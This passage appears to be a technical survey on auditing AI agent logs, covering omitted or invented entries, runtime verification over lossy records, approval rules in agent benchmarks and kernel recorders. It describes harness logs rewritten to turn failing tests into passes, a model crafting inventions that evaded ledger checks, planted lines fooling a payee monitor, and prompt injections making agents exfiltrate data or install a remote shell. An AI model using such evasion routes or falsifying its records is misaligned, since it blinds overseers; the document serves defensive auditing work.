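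Financial auditors have long made this kind of comparison. Zhao cites an international auditing standard that separates occurrence (the recorded events happened) from completeness (every event is on record). An auditor tests occurrence by looking for a log entry in the independent record, and completeness by looking for each independently recorded event in the log. For entry 5, the auditor would look for the email in the gateway's log, then check that every email attributed to the agent in the gateway's log also appears in the harness's log.

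Dai and colleagues built such a second record, which they call a ledger. A harness has to communicate with the model and act on its surroundings, so they placed a recorder at each of those points, outside the harness's control. One logs every request to the model and every reply. The other logs every process that starts, with its exit code, and every file that changes. A program splits the ledger and the harness's log into units, such as one reply, one set of tool arguments or one tool output, and compares them. One check, which they call the query, finds omissions, which are units in the ledger but not in the log. The reverse check finds inventions or rewrites, which are units in the log but not in the ledger.

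A finding from the reverse check is also a conclusion from absence. A reply's absence from the ledger shows that the model never gave it only if every reply passes through the recorder. The researchers therefore confined their later runs to an isolated network whose only exit was the logging proxy, and no outside connection succeeded. Catching an invented entry requires complete mediation of only the narrow channel between harness and model, which is much easier to arrange than complete mediation of everything an agent might do.

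On the 28 falsified aider logs, the two checks found every omission and every invented statement. In a harder test, the program checked 115 altered logs one at a time, without the originals, using comparison rules written beforehand. It reported 109 of the alterations: 43 of 44 omissions, 38 of 43 inventions and all 28 rewrites.

The false-alarm rate in that test is less certain. Harnesses legitimately write some text that never passes to or from the model, so the rules need exemptions. The reverse check flagged 37 of the 115 clean logs when it used only the exemptions the researchers had named beforehand, but only one after they read some of the logs and added more exemptions.

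They removed this doubt by committing all the rules and exemptions before running three of the harnesses with a third vendor's model. The checks then reported 64 of 66 alterations, and the reverse check flagged none of the 84 clean logs. When the researchers compared clean logs with the ledger of a different run, the reverse check flagged every one, which shows that the rules were not too lenient to find anything. On the other two harnesses, tested later under the same rules, the checks reported 52 of 56 alterations and raised no false alarms on 56 clean logs.

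The researchers also gave a language model the rules and the ledger and asked it to write inventions that would escape detection. All 65 attempts that used new text failed. All 35 that repeated a genuine passage from the same log succeeded, because the original rules checked only whether the ledger contained the passage, not how many times. With a one-line fix, the checks caught all 50 attempts in a second round, but the fix also caused false alarms on 2 of 21 clean logs from one harness.

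### What the comparison misses

A record of messages to and from a model proves only that they were sent. To test this, Dai and colleagues altered a harness so that it changed failing test results into passing ones before they reached the model or the log. The ledger's record of model traffic therefore contained the same false results as the log. But the process recorder had captured the true exit codes, and comparing these with the log revealed the changes in all 11 runs that had a failing result to change. The comparison flagged none of the 14 runs without tampering.

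An exit code contains much less information than the output it accompanies. This matters most at the end of a run, because the harness never sends the last tool output back to the model. If the harness rewrites that output in its log, the model traffic contains no copy to compare it with, and the exit code may not reveal the change. One of the two alterations missed in the test of 66 was of this kind. The reverse check also ignores the prompts that the harness writes, because no other party records where they came from. Someone could therefore add a fake user instruction to the log to make an unauthorized action look authorized.

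The process recorder logs file changes but not file reads. Independent evidence for the claim "the agent read customers.csv" would have to come from the model traffic, where the file's contents should appear in the request after the read. The ledger also doesn't cover effects beyond the machine. It can show that a program sending an email started and exited normally, but only the gateway or the recipient's mail server can show that the message arrived.

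Whoever operates the ledger could rewrite it, so an auditor who relies on it has to trust the operator unless an outside copy exists. For the 84 runs, the researchers obtained the model provider's own copies of all 708 calls, and the copies matched the ledger exactly. For the two harnesses tested later, the provider returned copies of only 72 and 74 percent of the calls. The tests used only coding harnesses, on tasks lasting at most seven minutes.

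### When a positive claim is sound

An auditor can assert that the agent did X if four conditions hold:

1. The entries state X in the sense asserted, with every detail it depends on. An entry for a request does not establish a delivery.
2. Those entries were true when written, and nobody has changed them since.
3. They identify this agent as the one that acted, or complete records exclude everyone else who could have.
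4. No further event could make the claim false.

Only the entries the claim relies on have to be true, and the log can have any number of gaps unless the auditor identifies the agent by elimination. "The agent read customers.csv" meets the conditions if entry 2 is accurate and records a completed read, not just a request. "The agent emailed report.pdf to the manager" needs more evidence than entry 5, which cannot show on its own that the message arrived.

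There is some evidence that the log entries of an unaltered harness are usually true. Dai and colleagues compared 395 untouched logs with their ledgers and found 33 that would mislead a reader. Nearly all the misleading differences were model output that the harness had left out. A harness stored its own text as though the model had written it in just one case. Ordinary harnesses in these tests omitted text far more often than they invented it, which is the pattern the assumption of a faithful log describes.

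If the harness may have invented entries, positive claims can fail too. Let T be what remains of the log after removing every entry that its writer could have invented. T is itself a compatible history, the one in which all the removed entries were inventions. Every other compatible history is T with further events added, so a positive claim is sound exactly when it is true of T.

In the customer report, the harness wrote every entry except the approval, so T contains only entry 4. An auditor could still assert that the approval service approved report.pdf, but not that the agent read customers.csv or sent an email. The auditor could also no longer use the log to refute "the agent never read customers.csv", because that requires a true entry for the read. If the harness had written the approval too, T would be empty and no claim that the agent did anything would be sound.

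Each independent record adds entries back to T. The gateway's delivery log restores the claim that the manager's copy of report.pdf went out, and a client identifier restores the claim that this agent sent it. The model provider's copy of the traffic restores claims about what the model requested. It may also show that the read took place. If the request after entry 2 contains the real text of customers.csv, the harness must have obtained that text somehow, regardless of what its own log contains.

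## How missing events affect claims about order and number

An auditor can wrongly accept the mixed claim "every email the agent sent had approval" if the log is missing an email, and wrongly reject it if the log is missing an approval. Many claims about order and number have the same problem. Researchers in runtime verification, which checks the recorded behavior of a running program against precise rules, have worked out which verdicts remain correct when events are missing.

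### Four operators and three verdicts

Most of this research writes its rules in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. A rule applies to a sequence of events, and four operators are enough here:

- F a, "eventually a": a happens at some point in the sequence.
- G a, "always a": a holds at every point.
- X a, "next a": a holds at the next point.
- a U b, "a until b": b happens at some point, and a holds at every point before it.

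These combine with "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "if ... then" (→). If a stands for reading payroll.csv, then G ¬a means that the agent never read it. G (a → F b) means that whenever a occurs, b occurs at the same point or later.

A monitor is a program that reads events as they arrive and checks whether they satisfy a rule. During a run, it has only the events so far. *What can we monitor over unreliable channels?* (Kauffman, Havelund and Fischmeister, 2021) therefore works mainly with three verdicts. The verdict is true if the rule holds however the sequence continues, false if it fails however the sequence continues, and "?" otherwise. For both F a (a eventually occurs) and G ¬a (a never occurs), the verdict is "?" until an a arrives. It then becomes permanently true for F a and permanently false for G ¬a. G ¬a can never become true during the run, because an a might still arrive.

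A finer scheme splits "?" into "presumably true" and "presumably false", depending on whether the rule still requires something to happen. For the rule G (a → F b), the verdict is "presumably false" after a sequence containing only a, because b must still occur, and "presumably true" after a sequence containing only an unrelated event.

The verdict "?" differs from "undecidable" as defined for logs because it reflects uncertainty about future events, which disappears when the run ends. In the customer report, entry 6 marks the end of the run, so a monitor could return true or false for the six entries it received. The auditor would still be unsure whether those entries record everything that happened.

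### Verdicts that survive loss

Kauffman and colleagues model an unreliable channel as a relation, a set of pairs (σ, σ′) in which σ is the original sequence of events and σ′ is the sequence the monitor received. Their motivating cases include a Mars rover, whose low-priority messages may arrive days late, and debugging hardware that drops data when too many events come at once. For loss, σ′ is either σ itself or σ with one event removed, and applying the relation repeatedly allows any number of losses. For an auditor, σ is the history and σ′ is the log. H(L) contains every history that repeated loss could turn into L, where only events on uncovered routes can be lost.

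A rule is *immune* to loss if σ and σ′ receive the same verdict in every pair. According to Kauffman and colleagues, the only rules immune to loss are those for which a monitor can never reach a definite verdict, such as "a happens infinitely often". F a is not immune, because if the system sends a and then c, and the channel loses the a, the verdict changes from true to "?".

A monitor for F a is still useful because its true verdict is reliable. Kauffman and colleagues call a verdict v *trustworthy* if, for every pair (σ, σ′), a verdict of v on σ′ guarantees a verdict of v on σ. Loss only removes events, so if the received sequence contains an a, the original does too. True is therefore trustworthy for F a, but "?" is not. For G ¬a, false is the trustworthy verdict, for the same reason.

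Once the run is over, "?" gives way to a definite verdict on the log, but one missing a would reverse it.

Two properties of rules extend this result beyond single events. A rule is *tolerant* if inserting any finite string of events into a sequence that satisfies it never produces a violation. It is *permissive* if inserting events into a sequence that violates it never repairs the violation. For example, "a eventually happens" (F a) is tolerant, and "a never happens" (G ¬a) is permissive. Kauffman and colleagues prove that when events are missing from a log, a verdict of true can be trusted for tolerant rules and a verdict of false for permissive ones. A claim that survives insertion is the same as a tolerant rule, except that insertions are limited to uncovered routes.

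Their theorems also go slightly too far in stating that these verdicts are trustworthy only for permissive rules. Take "the agent emailed the manager at some point and never deleted a file", which has the form F p ∧ G q, one of their own examples. A single logged deletion refutes it, whatever else is missing from the log. Yet the rule is not permissive, because a run with no email and no deletion violates it but would satisfy it if an email were inserted. When a claim joins two parts with "and", an auditor should therefore test each part separately, because a trustworthy refutation of either part refutes the whole claim.

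A verdict is trustworthy when one event may be missing if and only if it is trustworthy when any number may be missing. Reducing the number of events a channel can lose therefore makes no more verdicts trustworthy unless it reduces that number to zero. To see why the two conditions are equivalent, suppose that k losses can make a verdict of v wrong. We can order the sequences from the original to the final log so that each differs from the one before by at most one missing event. The verdict is not v for the original but is v for the final log, so it must change to v at some step. That step is a single loss between two possible sequences, so one possible loss is enough to make v untrustworthy.

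This theorem concerns a type of verdict across all possible logs, but an auditor has one particular log, for which a limit on the number of lost entries can matter. Suppose the claim is that the agent sent at most three emails, the log contains one, and an engineer can show that at most one entry is missing. The agent then sent at most two emails, so the claim is true. Without that limit, the auditor could not tell whether the claim was true.

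Losing events damages a log less than altering them does. If the channel can change one event into another, an auditor can't trust a definite verdict on any rule. This problem arises when the harness may have rewritten log entries.

### Common claims about order and number

The table below applies insertion to nine common patterns. It assumes that the run is over, that the log is faithful and its entries are in the right order, and that the log may be missing events of any kind at any point.

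| Claim | Can the log establish it? | Can the log refute it? | Insertions that show the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| a occurred | Yes | No | An unlogged a makes it true |
| a never occurred | No | Yes | An unlogged a makes it false |
| a occurred at least n times | Yes | No | More a's can bring the count up to n |
| a occurred at most n times | No | Yes | More a's can take the count past n |
| a occurred exactly n times | No | Only if the log has more than n | One more a spoils a count of n; more a's can complete a lower count |
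| a occurred, and b at some later point | Yes | No | Adding the missing a or b, or both, completes the pair |
| a occurred, and b immediately after it | No | No | Another event between them separates the pair; a new a and b side by side create one |
| Every a was followed by b | No | No | An a at the very end has no b after it; a b at the very end follows every a |
| No b occurred before the first a | No | No | A b at the start makes it false; an a at the start makes it true |

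Missing events affect the two rows about a pair of events differently. Inserting events never changes the order of the logged ones, so if b came after a in the log, it came after a in the history. But events that are adjacent in the log may have had many others between them in the history. For example, entries 3 and 4 of the customer report are adjacent, but report.py may have opened a hundred files between them.

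A rule can contain X, the "next" operator, without being fragile. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) uses X to define "at least n times". "At least once" is F a, and "at least n + 1 times" is F (a ∧ X (a occurs at least n times)), which means that a happens at some point and then at least n more times after that. The X only stops the rule from counting the same event twice. Inserting events cannot lower the count, so the rule is tolerant.

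Everyday wording often leaves a counting claim ambiguous. "The agent sent one email" could mean at least one or exactly one. Entry 5, if accurate, proves that the agent sent at least one, but "exactly one" also requires that it sent no others.

A record can show that something happened without showing how many times. Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues (2017), in *Monitoring for Silent Actions*, study monitors that receive this kind of record. In their example, a server may upload a copy of a request before answering it, retrying until the upload succeeds. They represent hidden activity by a single symbol that stands for one or more steps. An observer who receives the symbol can refute the claim that nothing happened between the request and the answer, but cannot tell whether there was only one step or more. Entry 3 gives an auditor similar information about report.py. The script ran for 40 seconds,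 so it did something, but the log does not show how many operations it performed.

Kauffman and colleagues assessed the practical effect of these limits using an earlier survey of rules that people had written for real systems. Of the rules that applied to a whole run, 37.2 percent required that something occur, never occur, always hold or occur only a limited number of times. Each of these rules has a verdict that can be trusted even when events are lost. Nearly all the others were about order, requiring either one event before another or a response to an event. Kauffman and colleagues conclude that many of the most common rules can be monitored over unreliable channels, but for the rules about order this is because they tolerate repeated events or never reach a definite verdict, not because they tolerate lost events.

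Even the 37.2 percent is of limited help in showing that an agent behaved well, because rules that something must never occur or must always hold are negative claims.

### When only one kind of event can be missing

The table's last two rows are discouraging because they assume that any event can be missing. Kauffman and colleagues point out that real channels may be more reliable. If a protocol guarantees delivery of high-priority messages and can lose only low-priority ones, some rules become monitorable that would not be if any message could be lost. An agent's log is similar when logging covers the routes for one kind of event but not those for another.

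When a claim depends on two kinds of event, adding an event of each kind can affect it differently. In "every email the agent sent had approval", an added email can make the claim false but never true, so emails are *harmful* to it. Approvals are *helpful*, because adding one can make the claim true but never false. If the log contains all the harmful events, missing events cannot overturn a verdict of true, because they can only be helpful ones. Likewise, they cannot overturn a verdict of false if the log contains all the helpful events.

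This gives four cases for the customer report. The right-hand column shows what would change if the log included the email to the manager but not its approval (entry 4).

| Emails in the log | Approvals in the log | Verdict with entries 4 and 5 | Verdict with entry 5 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | All | Sound | Refuted |
| All | Perhaps not all | Sound | Undecidable |
| Perhaps not all | All | Undecidable | Refuted |
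| Perhaps not all | Perhaps not all | Undecidable | Undecidable |

If the log has all the emails but perhaps not all the approvals, it can support a claim of compliance but not a claim of violation. Entry 4 shows that the one email had approval, and further approvals would not change that. Without entry 4, the auditor could not tell whether the email had approval, as with Zhao's lost grant records. If the log has all the approvals but perhaps not all the emails, the reverse holds. One unapproved email proves a breach, but an approved email does not show that any missing ones had approval.

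Whether the company can prove its claim depends on facts outside the log. If report.py could have used another mail server, some emails may be missing, and the claim is undecidable even if the approval service records every approval. If the network blocks every mail server except the gateway, and the gateway's log contains every message, then entries 4 and 5 are enough to make the claim sound, even if the approval service sometimes fails to record an approval. So an engineer should work on recording every email to be able to show compliance, and on recording every approval to be able to prove breaches.

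These results depend on how the rule is worded. Here an email counts as approved only if the service approved its attachment, so an unlogged email with a different attachment would break the rule whenever it was sent. If the rule required only *some* earlier approval, an unlogged email could break it only if it was sent before the first approval. For the customer report, this looser rule would make no difference, because the script ran before entry 4.

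The same method works for the other difficult rows. In "every a was followed by b", the a's are harmful and the b's are helpful. In "no b occurred before the first a", the b's are harmful and the a's are helpful. For "exactly n times", an added a can be helpful or harmful, depending on how many there are already, so establishing the claim requires a complete record of the a's. For "b immediately after a", an event of any kind can be harmful if it falls between the two, so establishing the claim requires complete coverage of everything the agent could have done during that interval.

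The auditor's claim that the agent sent no customer data out after reading it also involves two kinds of event in order. Adding a read or a transmission can make this claim false but never true, so it is an ordinary negative claim. It denies "a occurred, and b at some later point", where a is reading the data and b is sending it out. A logged read followed by a logged transmission would refute it. The customer report contains only the read, because the manager is inside the company and sending data to them doesn't count as sending it out. The claim is therefore undecidable if the script could have sent the data elsewhere.

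### Losses confined to one interval

Kauffman and colleagues assume that a monitor doesn't know whether or where events were lost. An auditor often knows more. In the customer report, if the script is the only route the log doesn't cover and nothing it started kept running after it ended, every unlogged event happened during the 40 seconds of entry 3.

*Runtime Verification of LTL on Lossy Traces* (Joshi, Tchamgoue and Fischmeister, 2017) covers transient losses, after which the monitor receives events again. It presents an algorithm that checks whether a monitor can soundly judge a given temporal logic formula despite such a loss, and builds the monitor if so. The paper calls a verdict monotonic if recovering the lost events would not change it. It tests the method on common rule patterns and on traces from Google's computing clusters and the media player MPlayer.

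*RitHM*, an earlier thesis (Joshi, 2015), includes G (a → F b), or "every a is followed by b", among the formulas that have a loss-tolerant monitor. Under unrestricted loss, a log can neither establish nor refute that claim. If the loss is transient, a log can sometimes establish it, because a b recorded after the gap follows every a that went missing inside it. If the log is complete from that b onwards and contains no later a, the claim is sound for a finished run, whatever happened in the gap.

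An example from the customer report is the claim that "every change to report.pdf was followed by an approval of the file". The script may have changed the file many times without leaving an entry, but the approval in entry 4 came after all those changes. The claim is therefore sound if entry 4 is accurate and no unlogged change could have happened after it. A child process that detached from the script and kept running could have changed the file after the approval, so anyone making the claim has to rule that out.

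The claim "No email went out before the first approval" does not benefit in the same way, because the gap comes before the approval. An unlogged email during the 40 seconds the script ran would make the claim false, and no later entry could make it true.

Other methods keep track of the uncertainty that missing events create. Kushwaha, Purandare and Dwyer (2020) build monitors that follow a lossy stream without raising false alarms, even though a loss leaves the monitor's state uncertain. Other methods assign probabilities to the events that may be missing.

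### One language for both kinds of uncertainty

Ferguson and colleagues observe that researchers have defined immunity and trustworthiness in several ways that do not look equivalent and are hard to compare without a common language. To provide one, they propose a logic called EDMon. Its operator D stands for "determines", and D A is true if A holds however the sequence of events continues. Other operators describe damage to the record. For example, [loss] A is true if A holds for every sequence that loss could produce from the present one.

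Reversing the relation leads from a log back to the sequences it could have come from. If we write loss⁻ for the reversed relation, then "true is a trustworthy verdict for A" becomes

D A → [loss⁻] D A,

required to hold at every point of every sequence. In words, if the received events determine that A is true, then the events of any sequence from which they could have come also determine it. Repeating the reversed relation any number of times gives a version of H(L) in which every event is open to loss.

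Ferguson and colleagues also prove that D [μ] A and [μ] D A are equivalent for every kind of damage μ in their logic. One can consider all the ways the run might continue and all the ways the record might be damaged in either order, with the same result. The two uncertainties are independent because they affect different parts of the sequence.

### Approvals and timestamps in recorded agent runs

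Rules that require approval before an action are among the most natural for agents, but checking a log against them requires a record of the approvals. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites researchers who replayed existing agent logs through a temporal-logic monitor and found that the logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps.

The finding comes from *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026), which applied MonPoly, an existing monitor for temporal rules about events and their data, to runs published by the makers of several agent benchmarks. AgentDojo tests whether instructions hidden in emails and other content can hijack an agent, STAC contains attacks assembled from individually harmless tool calls, and R-Judge is a collection of agent records labelled safe or unsafe. Each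 of the paper's five rules requires earlier approval for one class of risky action: deleting things, disabling protections, moving money, sending data out, and changing settings or devices.

The rules flagged 70.1 percent of the successful attacks on GPT-4o in AgentDojo and 71.8 percent of the STAC attacks. They also flagged 36 of 123 harmless AgentDojo runs (29.3 percent). This happened because the monitor hardly ever found an approval. It found none in the tool calls of 6,899 AgentDojo runs, and found approvals in only 6 of 483 STAC attacks and 2 of 571 R-Judge records. Without approvals, the rule "no payment without an earlier approval" means "no payment", and a search for tool names would have given the same results.

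Those alarms were wrong if the approvals happened but were missing from the records. To check, Kekatos and colleagues also searched the users' messages for language that granted permission. For comparison, they added τ-bench, a benchmark of airline and retail customer service whose rules require the agent to get the user's confirmation before it changes anything.

| Benchmark | Runs | Average user messages per run | Runs with an approval among the tool calls | Runs with an approval before the critical action, counting user messages |
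|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 6,899 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| STAC | 483 | 2.61 | 6 | 3 |
| τ-bench | 1,980 | 7.08 | 0 | 1,039 |

In AgentDojo, the user states the task in one message and sends no others, so nobody could have approved anything the agent proposed. The log is therefore not missing any approvals, and the verdict that a payment had no approval is correct. But the verdict is useless for detecting attacks, because it is equally correct for payments the user asked for in that first message.

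The τ-bench runs are a real case in which the tool-call log records every action but no approvals. None of the benchmark's 26 tools records an approval, so a monitor that reads only tool calls would conclude that no change was approved. In 1,039 runs (52.5 percent), the user had given permission before the change, each time in reply to a message in which the agent made no tool call. Also reading the conversation would remove most of these errors, but a search for permission-granting language cannot establish that the user agreed to that particular change.

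When a rule requires approval before a harmful step, the position of the approval matters as well as its presence. In the STAC data, a strict search of the users' messages found an approval in 39 of the 483 attacks, but only three had one before the harmful step.

The statement that the logs "never" included timestamps is true of AgentDojo, STAC and R-Judge, which are research collections that record only the order of calls. It is not true of all agent logs, since the OpenClaw transcripts that Gruber and Hilgert examined record the time of each tool result.

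If a single log keeps its entries in order, a reader can tell which of two logged events came first without timestamps, but checking a time limit requires them. Kekatos and colleagues demonstrated this with test logs they wrote themselves for a rule that data may leave only within 24 hours of consent. MonPoly accepted an export 12 hours after consent and flagged an identical export 48 hours after consent. Missing entries affect timed rules just as they affect untimed ones, because an unrecorded renewal of consent would make the second export legitimate.

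Timestamps also matter when an auditor combines logs from different writers. Entry 4 came from the approval service and entry 5 from the harness. If their clocks disagree by more than the time between the approval and the email, nobody can tell from the timestamps alone which came first. Kauffman and colleagues prove that when events may appear out of order, definite verdicts are trustworthy only for rules that depend on which events occurred, not on their order. An identifier that the service creates when it grants an approval would be better evidence of order. If the email's entry contains that identifier, and nobody could have guessed it in advance, the approval must have come first.

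Shah and Kathrotia propose that harnesses record the time, the approval's identifier and the number of times the agent has used that approval. This count would help settle claims about number, such as the claim that the agent never used one approval for two emails. They acknowledge that an attacker can still steer an agent onto a channel the harness does not log.

The approvals that support a verdict of compliance also have to be genuine. Kekatos and colleagues found that this condition can easily fail when they tested a more precise rule on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The rule lets the agent transfer money only to someone who appears earlier in the account data. It has the same form as the email rule, with the payee's earlier appearance in place of an approval. Compared with the cruder payment rule, it reduced the share of harmless runs flagged from 44 to 24 percent, though there were only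 25 such runs, and the share of successful attacks caught from 79.2 to 70.0 percent.

The researchers then planted one line in each flagged run that presented the attacker as an existing payee. The monitor accepted 94 percent of the 403 transfers it had previously flagged. When the researchers changed the rule to trust a payee only if the name appeared in the result of a lookup the agent had actually made, none of the planted lines worked, and the rule caught as many attacks as before. An attacker who could forge the lookup, or take over the tool that answers it, could still defeat the rule.

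## Negative claims limited to what the record fully covers

An auditor cannot tell from the customer-report log whether the agent sent email outside the company, because report.py might have used a mail server other than the gateway. The auditor may still be able to prove that nothing went to an outside address through the gateway. A log with many gaps can be complete for one kind of event, and gaps elsewhere in the log don't weaken a claim that denies only events of that kind.

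### Completeness for one kind of event

Let Y be a kind of event, such as a message to an outside address passing through the gateway. The claim "no Y occurred" is sound if three conditions hold:

1. Every route to Y passes a checkpoint that writes an entry for it.
2. The record from those checkpoints is intact for the whole period of the claim.
3. That record contains no Y.

The proof uses the same definition of a compatible history, but L now includes the gateway's log. Every compatible history consists of L plus events on uncovered routes. Condition 1 rules out a Y among those events, and L contains no Y, so "no Y occurred" is true in every compatible history.

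The second condition is easy to overlook because a log with no entries for ten minutes looks the same whether nobody sent anything or the gateway was not recording. If entries are numbered consecutively, a deletion from the middle of the log leaves a gap in the numbers. A routine entry every minute, whether or not there is traffic, shows that the recorder was running. The third condition is that each entry has enough detail, since a gateway log without recipients' addresses cannot show whether any message went outside.

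Attribution can be simpler for negative claims than for positive ones. If nobody sent an outside message through the gateway during the run, then the agent didn't. The auditor needs to work out who was using which account only if the log contains such a message.

### The email tool, the gateway and email

Suppose the manager had asked the agent to save the report instead of emailing it, so the log records no approval or email. Someone summarizing the run might write that the agent never called the email tool, that it sent nothing through the gateway, or that it sent no email. The first claim is about a tool, the second about a route, and the third about an effect, although all three sound alike.

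| What report.py did | "Never called the email tool" | "Sent nothing through the gateway" | "Sent no email" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent no message | True | True | True |
| Sent a message through the gateway | True | False | False |
| Sent a message through another mail service | True | True | False |

The harness's log can establish the claim about the tool, because every call to the email tool goes through the harness. The claim about the gateway requires the gateway's log. Neither log can establish that the agent sent no email, because a script could use another mail service and leave both logs unchanged. The claim about the tool is true in every row, so a worried reader learns almost nothing from it.

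The auditor can go from "sent nothing through the gateway" to "sent no email" only by showing that no email could leave by another route. A network rule can ensure this if it lets the agent's machine connect only to the gateway. Blocking only the network ports normally used for mail is not enough, because many mail services also accept messages over the web. Access to another machine inside the company also leaves a gap if that machine can forward mail.

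Restricting credentials can also support a negative claim. Suppose the company's mail provider accepts messages from company addresses only with a key, and only the gateway holds that key. The gateway's log then covers every email from a company address, so the key supports the claim "the agent sent no email from a company address". The script could still have logged in to a free mail account with its own password, so the claim about all email from that machine depends on the network rule.

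Either arrangement has to have been in force during the run. Today's firewall settings are weak evidence of last month's, so the auditor also needs a record of changes to them, or test connections made at the time, like those Dai and colleagues made from their isolated network. Engineers can also use such restrictions to limit what an agent can do where nothing records its actions.

### Declaring part of a record complete

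Database researchers call this kind of partial guarantee *local completeness*. In *Completeness Information and Its Application to Query Processing*, Motro argued that it is often unrealistic to assume a whole database is complete, although parts of it may be. Motro proposed recording which parts are complete, so that the system can tell a user whether the answer to a query is complete.

*Negative Statements Considered Useful* (2020) calls this policy the local closed-world assumption. Missing facts count as false for chosen classes or properties and as unknown for all others. For example, if the list of people Marie Curie advised is declared complete but the list of her awards is not, anyone missing from the first list counts as someone she didn't advise, while it remains unknown whether she won an award missing from the second.

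Levy (1996), in *Obtaining Complete Answers from Incomplete Databases*, studied queries that use both complete and incomplete parts of a database. The answer to such a query is complete if no addition to the incomplete parts could change it, which is the insertion test again. *Approximate Query Answering in Locally Closed Databases* lists Motro and Levy among several researchers who formalized local completeness in different ways.

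For a log, a local completeness statement specifies a kind of event and a period, such as "every message that passed through the gateway between the start and end of this run has an entry." One such statement can be enough to show that two things did not both happen, because only one of them needs a complete record, provided that record shows it didn't happen. For example, if a complete record of everything that left the company during the run is empty, the auditor's claim that the agent sent no customer data out after reading it is sound, no matter how many reads went unlogged.

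An auditor can write such declarations by listing what is complete and treating everything else as open, or by listing the known gaps and treating everything else as complete. Database researchers have studied both conventions. The first is safer for logs because someone will eventually forget to list a route. The forgotten route then counts as open, so the auditor returns "undecidable" for a claim that depends on it. If the auditor lists only the gaps, the forgotten route counts as complete, and the auditor may accept a false claim.

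### What remains of a policy after checking the log

When a claim is undecidable, the residual policy of Garg and colleagues shows which part of it is still open. Given a log and a rule that applies to every event of some kind, their algorithm produces the residue in three steps:

1. It finds every event in the log to which the rule applies.
2. For each event, it replaces each basic condition that the log settles with "true" or "false" and leaves the others as they are.
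3. It adds a clause that applies the same rule to any event it has not yet found.

Garg and colleagues prove that the original policy and the residual policy have the same truth value however the log grows. They also prove that, for the events found so far, the residual policy keeps only conditions whose truth the log leaves unknown.

Their worked example is a rule that a hospital must answer a patient's request for her records as soon as feasible and within 30 days. The log shows that Alice requested her medical record on day 3. After the first pass, the residue requires someone in the records department to answer her properly by day 33, and the rule to hold for every other request. The extended log also shows that Bob, who works in records, sent Alice a message on day 11. The second pass leaves three questions for a human auditor: whether the message contained her medical record, whether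 it was infeasible to answer on day 3, and whether it was infeasible to answer on day 7. Days 3 and 7 are the two earlier moments in the log. The residue also allows for another valid answer before the deadline, for further moments between day 3 and day 11 that may come to light, and for other requests.

The log's completeness matters for the clause about events not yet found. In the customer report, the residual condition that any email missing from the log also had approval can be marked as satisfied only if no email is missing. Similarly, Garg and colleagues treat a disclosure with no recorded consent as a breach only if the log is complete up to the time of the audit.

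Garg and colleagues distinguish four kinds of information a log may lack: human judgments, future events, facts stored at another site, and past events that nobody recorded. Because the algorithm marks each basic statement separately, a log can be complete for one kind of event and incomplete for another. In the version of the customer report without an email, an auditor could mark "a message went through the gateway" as false for the whole run and "a message went through another service" as unknown. To establish that the agent sent no email, the auditor would then only need to find out from the network's administrator whether a message went through another service.

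Some residues are large because the entries lack detail, even if no event is missing. In the paper's version of the main US health privacy rule, 578 of the 881 basic conditions depend on human judgment. By the paper's estimate, modest design changes, such as standard message formats, would let a program check 402 of those.

### A guarantee that ends where the framework ends

Developers can build software whose record cannot miss a particular kind of event. Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, proves this guarantee for a design called Agentic Redux. In this design, a language model derives the agents' roles and the system's rules from an ontology, which is a formal description of the things, processes and roles in a field. The paper covers two fields, billing for drug tests and the disclosure of software vulnerabilities.

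In this design, each agent sees only part of a shared state and can only propose changes to it. A central component, the meta-agent, computes the state a proposal would produce and checks it against the list of rules. It then approves the proposal, rejects it or refers it to a human.

Sterling's audit-log theorem states that each of these decisions adds exactly one entry to the log. The entry records the proposed action, the time, the verdict and, if the proposal was not approved, the rule that failed. No other step of the system adds an entry, and no step changes or removes one. Since only an approval can change the shared state, a log with no approval proves that the state did not change. For example, if the log contains no approved disclosure of a vulnerability, the system never moved that vulnerability's status to "disclosed".

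The theorem shows only that the system approved no disclosure of the vulnerability. An agent could still have disclosed it, just as an agent that sent nothing through the gateway could still have sent an email. An agent may consult a language model or another tool before it makes a proposal, and the proofs treat the tool only as a source of answers. If the tool also sends an email while producing its answer, the formal model does not represent that email, and the step in which the agent runs adds nothing to the log. Sterling explicitly leaves the harness, the sandbox and the accurate recording of outside signals out of scope.

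Some events inside the framework also go unlogged. The formal language allows a program to obtain a proposal from an agent without submitting it for a decision, and such a proposal does not appear in the log. The log can therefore support a claim that the meta-agent never considered an early disclosure, but not a claim that no agent ever proposed one.

### Recording in the operating system's kernel

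A script can bypass the harness, but it normally cannot open a file or a network connection without the kernel, the core of the operating system. A recorder in the kernel can therefore cover many routes. Three recent systems do this for agents with eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel when chosen events occur.

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a recorder that follows the agent's process and all its descendants. The recorder also reads the traffic between the agent and its model where the software encrypts and decrypts it, so it can match each of the model's replies to the actions that follow. In one test, a hidden instruction on a web page made a coding agent send the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. The recorder captured the whole sequence, from the page request to the transmission, in 521 events.

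An agent can also affect processes that are not its descendants, because one program can leave a file for another to use. Agent-Warden, by Cui and colleagues, marks the agent's process, every process it starts, every file those processes write and every process that later reads such a file. In their test, an agent's script wrote a temporary file and renamed it, and an unrelated monitoring program later read it. A trace kept by the agent's application did not connect the read to the agent, but Agent-Warden did in all 120 runs, 30 for each combination of two processor types and two ways of storing the marks.

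*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends the marks to network connections and ties each connection to the model exchange that started it. Bao and colleagues had an agent install an hourly job that opened a remote command line for an attacker. The operating system's scheduler ran the job later, outside the agent's family of processes, and AgentLoupe still traced it to the original request. They argue that AgentSight would miss this attack because of its design, but leave a direct comparison on such cases to future work.

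| Recorder | What it records | Whose actions it follows | Known gaps | Slowdown in its own tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSight | Program starts, file opens, network connections, model traffic | The agent's process and its descendants | Processes outside that family | 0.4 to 4.9%, average 2.9% |
| Agent-Warden | Process starts and exits; reads, writes and renames of ordinary files | Descendants, and any process that reads a marked file | Some forms of file access; pipes, sockets and network endpoints | 0.2 to 3.5% |
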